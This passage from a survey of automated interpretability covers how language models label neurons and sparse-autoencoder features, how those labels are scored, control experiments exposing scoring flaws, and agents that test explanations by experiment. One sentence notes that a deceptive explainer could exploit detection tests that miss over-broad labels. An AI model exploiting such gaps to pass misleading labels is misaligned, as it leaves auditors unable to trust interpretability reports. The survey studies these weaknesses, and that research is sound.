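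Paulo and colleagues also swapped which models wrote and scored the explanations, and found some evidence that models don't grade their own explanations too generously. When Llama-3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the same set of explanations, both gave a median of 0.76 on fuzzing, while on detection Llama gave 0.74 and Claude gave 0.72. Explanations written by Claude and by Llama scored within 0.01 of each other on both tests, as did explanations that people wrote for 100 features. On simulation, which is harder, the human explanations had a higher median, at 0.36 against 0.30 for Claude's and 0.29 for Llama's.

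It is unclear whether Llama-3.1 70B explains a smaller Llama model better than it explains Gemma. Features from the largest Llama SAE scored 0.83 on detection and those from the Gemma SAE scored 0.74, but the difference may come from SAE size. The Llama SAE had twice as many features, and Gemma's larger SAE also scored higher than its smaller one. When Paulo and colleagues scored individual neurons, Gemma's scored higher, at 0.59 against 0.53 for Llama, whereas a real family advantage should have appeared in both comparisons.

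### Explainers trained to score well

Researchers can also use the score to choose between explanations. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the interpretability organisation Transluce did this in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* for all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each neuron, an explainer writes many candidate descriptions from slightly different sets of passages, and a simulator selects the one that best predicts activations on text the explainer has not seen. Of five candidates for one neuron, the best listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and scored 0.86. The other four, about technical terms, capital letters, official documents and stability, scored between 0.01 and 0.28.

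Choi and colleagues started with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the explainer. They had it write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons and fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones. The fine-tuned model then wrote 25 descriptions of every neuron, and the best one for each neuron went into a public database. The process cost about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 in total. The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people.

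This reverses OpenAI's finding that people do better, but the comparison favours the machine descriptions. Each was the one of 25 that the simulator scored highest. The simulator was also a copy of the subject model that Choi and colleagues had fine-tuned, first on randomly chosen descriptions of neurons and then on the highest-scoring ones, which trained it to turn GPT-4o-mini's style of description into activations. The machine descriptions may well be as good as an expert's, and Choi and colleagues call the two similar in quality, but the lead of 0.06 could come entirely from the selection and the training.

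Finally, they also trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as an explainer, using database descriptions of 8,000 neurons. It scored higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, although GPT-4o-mini had written the descriptions the Llama explainer learned from. This is poor evidence that a model explains itself best, even though the explainer, simulator and subject all shared the same starting weights. The Llama explainer trained on four times as many neurons as GPT-4o-mini, and on descriptions from an explainer that had already improved once. It also read marked passages, as any other model could, and had no direct access to its own activations.

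### Describing what a feature does to the output

All of these labels leave out the feature's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. The text that activates it has no simple pattern, and its label scored only 0.6 on detection. When they scored explanations of what features do to the output, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on average than features with high ones. A poor score can therefore mean that a feature is better explained by its effect on the output than by the text that activates it.

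Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, propose two ways to describe the output side. One of them needs no text at all. A language model ends with a matrix W that turns the final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Applying the same matrix to the feature's own direction v gives

w = W · LayerNorm(v)

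where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step. The highest entries of w belong to the tokens that the feature promotes and the lowest to those it suppresses, and the explainer writes a description from the top and bottom 50. The other method runs the model on 32 short random prompts with and without the feature forced to a high value, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most.

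One feature is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it promotes words related to war. Together, these facts suggest a feature for trade wars and bidding wars, which neither the input description nor the output description would suggest alone. The researchers compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features. The descriptions matched for 41 features, complemented each other as in this example for 23, and had no clear connection for 13. For the other 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description.

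Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored descriptions with an input test and an output test. In the input test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reads a description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the feature is more active on average in the sentences meant to activate it. In the output test, the subject model writes three sets of text, one with the feature turned up and two with other features turned up instead. A judge model then picks the set that matches the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. Descriptions based on activating text typically did better on the input test, and output-based descriptions typically did better on the output test. The gap varied by model and feature type, and the largest gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points. Descriptions that combined the two kinds of evidence usually did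 best on both tests.

The output methods also helped researchers activate features that were thought to be dead because no text in a large collection had activated them. The researchers used the tokens and descriptions from these methods to write test prompts for 1,850 dead features of Gemma 2 2B's SAEs. They activated 62 per cent of those from the residual stream and 9 per cent of those from MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start marker and a single token. An auditor who relied only on activating text from that collection would have had no labels for these features.

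The input test depends less on the grader than the output test does. In the input test, the grader only supplies sentences, and the result depends on the subject model's real activations. If the grader misreads a description in the same way as the explainer did, the sentences will fail to activate the feature. This makes the input test a more independent check than simulation or detection, although it is easy to pass, since any difference in the right direction counts. In the output test, the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which had also written most of the descriptions.

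### Labels in a fixed format

A grader has less room for interpretation when the label is more precise. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free-text labels with a small formal language modelled on the search patterns that programmers use. A label can specify an exact string, all the forms of a word (such as "color", "colors" and "coloring"), or any member of a category. It can also restrict a match to a context or put patterns in sequence. For example, the label for a feature that is active on politicians' surnames after their titles is a political title followed by a last name.

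The experiment covered 100 features per layer from SAEs on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, with GPT-4o-mini as both explainer and grader. The formal labels performed about as well as ordinary ones on tests that included detection and fuzzing, even though GPT-4o-mini had learned the format from only a short definition and a few examples. They were also shorter. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 for labels written with a version of Paulo and colleagues' prompt. The formal label for one feature was the string "54", while the free-text label was a guess about years, times and numbers connected with events.

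Short exact labels are also easier to check independently, because an ordinary program can find every occurrence of "54" in a text and compare the result with the feature's activations, without a language model as grader. Labels that name a category still need a language model to decide, for instance, whether "chairman" is a political title.

### Scores and family ties in 2026

Detection and fuzzing scores do not seem to have changed much. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports medians of 0.75 and 0.76, almost the same as Paulo and colleagues found the year before. One of the most recent systems, *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), uses a different measure. It fine-tunes three of Google's Gemma 3 models to explain features of their own SAEs without seeing any activating text. Like the explainers in *Training Language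 Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, these work from the model's internal numbers. The system adds the feature's direction to the explainer's activations partway through the network, and the remaining layers learn to turn it into a description.

The training examples came from Neuronpedia, a public collection of SAE features with labels that other language models wrote from activating text. A judge model first removed the poorer labels. Meng and colleagues then measured how often the new descriptions matched Neuronpedia's on features left out of the training. The 27-billion-parameter model did best, at an early layer, where its descriptions matched for 52.3 per cent of 1,000 ordinary features, 56.1 per cent of 1,000 with especially reliable labels, and 80.5 per cent of 200 that were given the most importance in the SAE's training. Before fine-tuning, the same model's descriptions matched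 less than 3 per cent of the time. Match rates were lower at deeper layers and in smaller models, and the 1-billion-parameter model never exceeded 36 per cent.

Meng and colleagues point out that agreement with a reference label does not show that a description is correct. A verbalizer that learned from Neuronpedia's labels can repeat their mistakes and will score well for doing so. A better description can also score worse. For a feature whose strongest activation was always on the word "forever", Neuronpedia's label was about lasting and eternal states, while the verbalizer wrote "forever". The verbalizer's answer is clearly better, but it matches the reference less well than a copy of Neuronpedia's vaguer label would.

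The table below shows how the models in each study were related to one another.

| Study | Subject | Explainer | What decided the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 | GPT-4's simulated activations |
| Paulo and colleagues | Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B | Mainly Llama-3.1 70B | Mainly Llama-3.1 70B's yes-or-no answers |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPT-4o-mini, later a copy of the subject | Activations simulated by a copy of the subject |
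| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B, GPT-2 small | GPT-4o-mini | The subject's activations on Gemini's sentences; GPT-4o-mini's choice of text |
| Boggust and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B | GPT-4o-mini | Mainly GPT-4o-mini's judgements |
| Meng and colleagues | Gemma 3 (1B, 4B and 27B) | A copy of the subject | Agreement with Neuronpedia's labels |

Explainers are rarely closely related to their subjects. The survey by Feldhus and Kopf lists fourteen studies in which a language model wrote the descriptions. In about half of them, the explainer's developer had also made at least one of the subjects, but this was most often a GPT-4 model explaining a version of GPT-2. Explainers and graders are closely related much more often, and in several studies they were the same model. Paulo and colleagues' swap suggests that this did little harm to detection and fuzzing scores.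 But Llama-3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both strong models, and a label that misled both would have scored well with either, which is a concern because strong models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

Among these studies, the explainers most closely related to their subject models were checked least independently. Choi and colleagues scored their Llama explainer with a simulator that had the same starting weights, and Meng and colleagues compared their verbalizer's descriptions with the kind of label it had trained on. A model from another company could easily score the verbalizer's descriptions by detection, using text Neuronpedia already has that activates these features. At the prices Paulo and colleagues gave in 2024, grading a test set of 1,000 features with Llama-3.1 70B would cost about six dollars.

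## Control experiments on the scores

An outside grader guards only against errors in which the explainer and the grader misread the same words in the same way. A wrong label can still score well with any grader if the test passages don't expose the mistake. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments to find out how often this happens. Some hold the labels to a stricter standard, while others run the scoring procedure on something that should fail, such as an untrained network, and check whether it does.

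### GPT-4's best labels on new text

If a neuron's label is "days of the week", the neuron should be active on every day of the week and on nothing else. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons against this standard in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had scored at least 0.8, so they were testing OpenAI's highest-scoring labels.

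For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and wrote a sentence around each. To catch cases where the neuron was active on text that didn't fit the label, the researchers searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 classified that text as fitting the label or not. They then checked the sentences by hand and dropped the few that were wrong or ambiguous.

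On average, the neuron was active on 64 per cent of the sentences that fit its label (the precision). The label covered only 50 per cent of the text on which the neuron was active (the recall). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.50 / 1.14 = 0.56

Labels paired with randomly chosen neurons scored 0, so GPT-4's labels contain information. But the neuron labeled "days of the week" was inactive on a sentence about Thursday's grocery shopping and active on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. GPT-3.5 has the same developer as GPT-4 and GPT-2. Interpreting vague labels the way GPT-4 did would have raised the figures, so the choice of GPT-3.5 is unlikely to explain the poor result.

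Among these 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's score. OpenAI's scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow tends to hide any relationship. Still, nobody could have used the score to tell which of these high-scoring labels were reliable.

### Labels that cover too much

OpenAI's score seldom catches a label that is too broad. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the label "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI scored each label on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", so the mistake shows up only if one of the random five contains "2001". If one excerpt in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance of that is about 5 in 10,000. The label will almost always get a perfect score, even though the neuron is inactive on one of the two years the label names.

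Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether scoring formulas penalize labels that are too narrow or too broad. They start from a correct label and the list of inputs it covers. Deleting half of the list at random imitates a label that is too narrow, and adding an equal number of wrong inputs imitates one that is too broad. A sound formula should give a lower score in both cases. They tried 18 formulas on neurons from image and language models, and only five did this reliably: ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, F1 and two relatives of F1.

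OpenAI's formula is a correlation, but the way OpenAI selects excerpts makes it less reliable. When the inputs were a fair sample, adding wrong labels lowered the correlation for 99.9 per cent of neurons. When half of the inputs were the ones that activated the neuron most strongly, it did so for only 60 per cent. The researchers also tested neurons whose function they knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, and measured how well each formula ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation scored 0.88 out of 1 on a fair sample and 0.66 on the half-and-half sample.

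Detection scoring can also miss labels that are too broad. A test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages measures balanced accuracy, the average of the grader's accuracy on the two groups. In the experiments of Oikarinen and colleagues, balanced accuracy fell for only 54 per cent of neurons when the label became too broad. Suppose a feature is active in 100 of 100,000 passages, and its label covers those 100 and another 100 where the feature is inactive. Half the passages the label covers are then wrong. But a detection test that draws 100 of the 99,900 inactive passages will, about nine times in ten, include none that the label wrongly covers. A perfect grader will then give the label a perfect score. A deceptive explainer, like those in the experiments of Lermen and colleagues, could take advantage of this.

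Tests in which a model writes new text from the label have the opposite bias. If a neuron responds to all pets and its label is "dogs", every sentence about dogs will activate it and the label will pass. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test is of this type. The two kinds of test therefore work best together.

### Scoring without reading the label

A grader can also do well for reasons unrelated to the label. Neuronpedia stores the results of many fuzzing runs, which are tests with marked tokens. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined how the software had built the passages for 500 random SAE features of GPT-2 small. Active passages were 17 tokens long, and in 91 per cent of them the strongest activation fell on the ninth token, which therefore nearly always had a mark. In inactive passages, the ninth token almost never had one.

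Chen compared the language models that had done the grading, mostly Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.1 70B, with rules that use no label at all:

| Test items | Rule | Rule's score | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, fuzzing | Answer yes if the ninth token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, fuzzing | Answer according to the number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| OpenAI's files, simulation | Predict activity throughout the first five excerpts | 0.227 | 0.160 (GPT-4) |

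The first two rows give balanced accuracy, and the third gives a correlation over 400 neurons. The third rule works because OpenAI's files list each neuron's five strongest excerpts first. GPT-4 did not see that order when it made its predictions, so the result reflects how the test data is ordered and is not evidence that GPT-4 cheated.

The first figure is less certain than the second. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to rebuild them from the software's code, guessing the version. If the marks in inactive passages had been at random positions, the ninth-token rule would have scored 0.880, too close to the graders' 0.838 to be clearly better. The rule based on the number of marks doesn't depend on their positions.

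Chen found a similar flaw in delphi, the open-source package that grew out of the work of Paulo and colleagues. Its current version always marks the same position in inactive passages, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978. The package also showed the explainer 10 of the 50 active passages later used to test each feature.

It is much less clear whether any of this has misled researchers. Only 16 items per grader had marks pointing to the wrong answer, and the language models rarely followed those marks. Chen also scored 49 features twice with Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, first on Neuronpedia's passages and then on ordinary text cut at random points. The average correlation fell from 0.478 to 0.331, perhaps partly because the new passages were longer, but the features ranked similarly both times (rank correlation 0.73). So a published score may be too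 high while comparisons between features remain roughly right.

One of Chen's controls, shuffling the labels, is easy enough to use everywhere. On the ordinary text, Jev scored 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.194 and 0.019. Those gaps are good evidence that both models use the labels. Simulators trained on flawed passages are more suspect. A small model that Chen trained on Neuronpedia's passages scored 0.526 on new features, and the same model trained without any labels scored 0.438. Choi and colleagues also trained a simulator to score labels, but Chen did not examine it.

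### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training began, and others had random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Llama-3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE and graded the labels by fuzzing. For comparison, Heap and colleagues ran the trained models on noise, giving every occurrence of a word a new random embedding so that no feature could track anything.

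In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The scores differed more in the smallest model, and in earlier work on one-layer networks they did separate trained networks from random ones. A high average score for an SAE is weak evidence that its features reflect anything the model learned, though Heap and colleagues note that the results don't show that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

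Random networks probably score well because they preserve the identity of each word. The word "tasks" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, random layers turn it into another fairly consistent list, and an SAE can find a direction for it. A feature that is active on one word is easy to describe. The researchers found that in trained networks, features in deeper layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if the layers were building more abstract concepts. In random networks, features stayed tied to one token or a few, but the scores did not reflect this difference.

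Some of the labels were also wrong in misleading ways. One feature in a random network was most active on "Stark", as in Tony Stark and the town of Starkville, but Llama's label described nouns for people or entities that possess something or have authority over it. An auditor who trusted that label would believe that an untrained network had a concept of authority. Another feature responded to the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov", and its label listed common nouns, proper nouns and adjectives in various contexts. Llama had been given a few passages and asked to find what they had in common, with no instruction to deceive.

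This control works whatever family the explainer belongs to, because the same model labels both networks. Any general tendency to write flattering or easily graded labels raises both scores, so the difference between them is the relevant measure.

### Features that miss what their labels describe

Sometimes the label describes its examples correctly and the problem is in the feature. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how reliably a feature activates on text similar to its activating examples. For each feature, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating passages without a label and had it write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new passages that activate it.

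The researchers started from 10,000 features of an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. They dropped the rare features and those that went inactive when their own passages were shortened, which left 2,061. Of these, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on a standard label test. Of those 1,347, 82 (about 6 per cent) were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. The proportion may differ among the dropped features.

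Imitations might have failed to activate a feature because GPT-4.1-mini wrote them poorly. To test this, people compared passages with the feature's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79 per cent of the 62 failed imitations "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83 per cent of genuine activating passages.

One known cause of low sensitivity is feature overlap. When an SAE has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, the pressure to keep few features active can leave the mathematics feature inactive on algebra. Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity, which is a problem for developers who build them to find rarer concepts. An auditor watching a feature labelled "harmful requests" would learn something from its activation, but could not conclude from its inactivity that no harmful request had arrived.

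Researchers can also test, without using a label, whether the passages that activate a feature have anything in common. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), the task is to find the intruder among five passages, four that activate a feature and one that does not. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features of a small language model and were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs.

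On the same 56 features, the scores of four strong models from four companies (Llama-3.1 70B, Alibaba's QwQ 32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) had correlations of 0.85 to 0.91 with each other, but only 0.77 to 0.84 with the human scores. Strong models may share a way of reading text that differs slightly from the human way. Noise in the human scores could also explain the gap, and those scores were bound to be noisier because each person saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages per feature, compared with 100 for each model. The models mostly gave features lower interpretability scores than people did, which suggests that they weren't picking up patterns invisible to humans.

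### Whether the model uses the concept

All these tests concern the text that goes with a neuron or feature, but a neuron might be active on years without the model using it to handle years. Huang and colleagues tested this by patching. They gave the model "The year after 2023 is", which it should complete with 2024, and replaced the values of chosen neurons with those from a run on "The year after 2000 is". If the neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001.

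The experiment covered numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time, which together account for about 80,000 of GPT-4's labels. For verbs, it tested whether swapping the "verb" neurons changed the tense of the next verb. For verbs, places and time, swapping the neurons that GPT-4 had labelled with the concept changed the answer about as often as swapping the same number of neurons chosen at random. Swapping the number neurons changed the answer more often than swapping random ones.

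GPT-4's labels were little help in finding the neurons that mattered, and a simpler method worked far better. The researchers picked the neurons whose activations best matched the relevant words in the test prompts. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of neurons chosen this way accounted for about 80 per cent of the whole layer's effect. This suggests the test was fair to the labels, even though no single neuron changed an answer on any task and a concept may be spread over hundreds of neurons.

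Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, dispense with the explainer and with text as well. An SAE feature has two directions, one in the encoder that determines when it is active and one in the decoder that it adds to the residual stream. Multiplying the encoder direction by the subject's embedding matrix gives a score for each token, highest for those that should activate the feature:

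input scores = encoder direction × (embedding matrix)ᵀ

To find the tokens a feature promotes, Liu and Deng apply essentially the same calculation to its decoder direction as Gur-Arieh and colleagues do. Liu and Deng count the feature as having a word-level meaning if its ten highest tokens look alike, have similar embeddings and stand out clearly from the rest. One such feature of Gemma 2 9B has "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen" among its top tokens.

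About a quarter of the features in Gemma 2's SAEs qualified on the output side, averaged over the layers. The share depends on the researchers' cut-offs, but the pattern across layers was stable when they varied them. In Llama-3.1 8B, features in early layers were mostly tied to the tokens that activate them, and features in late layers to the tokens they promote. A feature that does not qualify may still have a specific effect, such as changing which earlier tokens the next layer attends to.

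To test the method, they set single features to zero and measured the change in the score the model gave to each feature's top token. They paired each qualifying feature with a non-qualifying one that had the same strength and was active at the same place. The qualifying feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and layer. They also gave Llama-3-70B the token lists without their own verdicts, and its verdicts closely matched theirs (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The main evidence comes from the subject model's own weights and outputs, and the use of a language model as judge is optional.

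### Rewriting a layer from its labels

If a set of labels accurately described what a layer does, one could remove part of the layer and work out its activations from the labels. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, attempted this with the sixth layer of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. They first trained a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. Paulo and colleagues' pipeline labelled its 32,768 features, of which 32 were active at a time. Given each label and a piece of text, Llama 3 8B predicted how active the feature would be on the last token, and the transcoder's decoder turned those predictions into the layer's output.

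The damage raises the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. To show how large the increase was, the researchers compared the loss with that of Pythia at earlier points in its training.

| What replaces the original MLP | Performance comparable to |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its real activations | Pythia after 25% of its training |
| Transcoder with activations predicted from the labels | Pythia after 10–15% of its training |
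| Nothing (output set to zero) | About the same as the row above |

Using the labels therefore gave about the same result as removing the MLP altogether. An SAE on the residual stream at the same layer gave similar results. When the researchers replaced randomly chosen features instead of those with the best-scoring labels, the model did worse than with the corresponding part of the transcoder set to zero.

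Most of the trouble came from false positives. A simulator that correctly leaves off 99 per cent of the inactive features will still wrongly turn on about 330, ten times the number that should be active. Llama correctly left off only about 80 per cent, which produced more than 6,000 false activations per token. To correct for this, the researchers rescaled each feature's predictions to match how often and how strongly it is actually active. This removed most of the false activations but also many of the true ones. Without the correction, the model performed as if it had barely been trained.

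The simulator may be partly responsible for the poor result. In the intruder task, the similar Llama-3.1 8B was right only 27 per cent of the time, barely above chance, so a stronger model might have used the same labels better. The result was also sensitive to how accurately the researchers estimated the rescaling, and with a better estimate the rewritten model did beat the one with a zeroed MLP. Checking this properly would have taken a lot of computation, since even 10,000 prompts required 327 million predictions. The ordinary scores were still somewhat informative, because labels with higher detection scores gave fewer false positives and missed fewer real activations, but the labels were nowhere near accurate enough to replace the layer.

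### Checks that need no language model

These experiments depend on language models to very different degrees.

| Check | What a language model does | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| All and only the described inputs (Huang and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 writes and sorts test sentences | GPT-2 XL's activations |
| Swapped activations (Huang and colleagues) | Nothing beyond GPT-4's original labels and scores | GPT-2 XL's answers |
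| Labels made too narrow or too broad (Oikarinen and colleagues) | Nothing, when the correct labels are known | Whether the score falls |
| Rules that ignore the label (Chen) | Nothing | Real activity in each passage |
| Random networks (Heap and colleagues) | Llama-3.1 70B writes and grades labels | Gap between trained and random |
| Sensitivity (Tian and colleagues) | GPT-4.1-mini writes similar passages | Gemma 2 2B's activations |
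| Intruder detection (Paulo and Belrose) | Several models pick the odd passage out | Which passage is inactive |
| Reading the weights (Liu and Deng) | Nothing, apart from an optional comparison | The subject's weights and outputs |
| Rewriting a layer (Paulo and Belrose) | Llama 3 models write labels and predict activations | Pythia's loss |

Four of the nine control experiments use no language model of their own, so the explainer's relationship to the subject can't bias them. Of these four, only the swapped activations test labels that an explainer wrote, and they test them in groups, by concept. The other three test scoring formulas, test data or features. A label in ordinary English has to be interpreted before anyone can compare it with an activation, and with millions of features a language model does the interpreting. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than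 30 per cent of GPT-4's labels, and nobody can say exactly which inputs "pizza and related food items" covers. They suggest writing explanations in something closer to a programming language, as Boggust and colleagues later did with their formal labels.

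## Agents that test their own explanations by experiment

A language model that labels a neuron from marked passages writes the label once, and others check it later. An interpretability agent does part of this checking itself before settling on an answer, using inputs or interventions that could disprove its explanation. OpenAI's 2023 pipeline did this on a small scale by letting GPT-4 test its labels on counterexamples. Newer agents run more rounds of tests, write their own code, and can change the subject model's activations as well as read them.

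Testing explanations by experiment makes an explainer more independent when it is related to the model it studies, because the result comes from that model and is the same whichever company built the agent. But the agent still decides what to test and what the result means.

### One loop from start to finish

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, followed their agent, HyVE, as it investigated a circuit whose workings they knew. The circuit is in a two-layer transformer that reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the sequence c, x, a, the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. HyVE receives a few such examples and the names of the circuit's two components, an MLP in the first layer and an attention head in the second, but no description of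 the task.

HyVE, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the underlying model, first wrote code to record the MLP's output for different letters. The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the outputs for other letters, which were within 0.07 of each other. HyVE hypothesised that the MLP detects whether a letter is "x" and gives the same output wherever the letter appears.

HyVE then designed a patching experiment that replaced the MLP's output at an "x" with its output for another letter, and afterwards did the reverse. If the hypothesis is right, the first replacement should make the rest of the network treat the "x" as an ordinary letter, and c, x, a should give 0, 0, 0. The normalised effects were about 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 would normally mean a complete change. HyVE accepted the hypothesis, and its description matched the program used to build the subject.

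If the patch had done nothing, HyVE would have proposed a new hypothesis, with the failed one in its prompt. It is instructed to treat an ambiguous result as a refutation. It gets three hypotheses per component and five attempts per stage at running its code. If no hypothesis survives, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation.

### From black-box functions to feature labels

The first benchmark for this kind of work, FIND (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), used functions that were built to have known behaviour. An interpreter could try inputs and see outputs, and the researchers compared its description with the known behaviour. In 2024 several of the same people applied the approach to image models with an agent called MAIA. The correct description of a real neuron isn't known in advance, so researchers again had to work out how to judge the agent.

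*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop of explanation and experiment to SAE features. GPT-5 reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes four competing explanations. It writes a test sentence for each explanation and reads the feature's activation when the subject model processes that sentence. It can then accept, reject or rewrite the explanation, or test it again. One feature of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B had a one-shot label about English contractions ending in "n't". The feature was inactive on "won't" and "don't", so SAGE narrowed the label to "can't".

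Han and colleagues compared SAGE's labels with one-shot labels on two measures, using GPT-5 to write both sets. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written from the label alone, that activate the feature to at least half its highest known value. Predictive accuracy is the correlation between simulated and real activations, similar to OpenAI's score. Across four layers in each of three subject models, average generative accuracy rose from 0.30 with one-shot labels to 0.59 with SAGE, and average predictive accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.71.

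The smaller gain is more informative because SAGE keeps explanations whose test sentences activate the feature, which is roughly what the generative test measures. That test also favours labels that are too narrow. Each layer contributed only ten features, so a difference of 0.07 is a rough estimate.

Some of SAGE's labels also read more like lists of test results than explanations. According to one label, a feature responds to "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" but not to "Amsterdam" or "hamster". That may be accurate, but it gives little idea of how the feature will respond to a word that SAGE never tried.

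GPT-OSS-20B, one of the three subjects, is an OpenAI model like GPT-5. Its generative accuracy rose by 0.33 on average, compared with 0.30 for Google's Gemma 2 2B and 0.23 for Qwen. These differences are not evidence of a family advantage, because the comparison used only 40 features per model, taken from different kinds of SAE and transcoder.

### Does refinement beat the first guess?

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando) presents InterpAgent, which tests its labels more formally. For each explanation, InterpAgent writes twelve prompts that should activate the feature and twelve similar ones that should not, and runs them through a Gemma 2 model. It scores the explanation on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing, a language model's rating, and the gap between activations on the two sets of prompts. It then ranks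 the competing explanations on each measure and averages the ranks. For one feature, the one-shot label was about knowledge and understanding in technology. The refined labels added that the text was informal French, and the best of them had an average rank of 1.92, against 4.07 for the one-shot label.

A refined label came top for 64 per cent of features with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando take this as a consistent improvement over one-shot labels. But each one-shot label competed against as many as four refined ones. If all five were equally good and the ranking were random, a refined label would win 80 per cent of the time. The share of features for which each label came top looks much like that:

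| Agent (layer) | One-shot label | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (17) | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% | 200 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (17) | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% | 60 |
| GPT-4o-mini (13) | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% | 1,500 |

Gemini's one-shot labels won almost exactly as often as expected by chance, and GPT-4o-mini's won nearly twice as often as that. If the loop stopped early for some features, fewer refined labels competed, and their expected win rate by chance would be somewhat lower than 80 per cent. Even so, the win rates don't show that refinement helps. A fairer test would compare the one-shot label with only the final refined label, on new text. Gemini, which shares a developer with Gemma, doesn't appear to do better than Claude.

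The measures are also noisy. Two of the refined labels for the French feature give nearly the same description, informal French about technology and troubleshooting. Activations on the prompts that should activate the feature were 2.5 standard deviations higher than on the controls with one label and 0.7 lower with the other. Twelve prompts of each kind are too few to distinguish labels that differ in a word or two.

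InterpAgent can also intervene on features. When Marin-Llobet and Ferrando amplified a feature that InterpAgent had linked to Spanish language and culture, Gemma continued "Hello, my name is" with "Carlos" instead of "Michael". Such an intervention tests whether the feature affects the output, but by default the result doesn't count towards the ranking.

The strongest evidence for the system comes from a different model, a small transformer trained on Python code with most of its weights forced to zero, which makes its neurons easier to read. Its developers had spent about a day identifying by hand four neurons that handle closing quoted strings. InterpAgent sorted prompts into 16 kinds of Python syntax, looked for neurons that were especially active on one kind, and found two of the four in under two minutes. It missed one because that neuron is active on both single and double quotes, which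 were separate categories, and the other because InterpAgent measured activations at a different point in the network. The search was statistical, so the agent could not have just remembered the answer.

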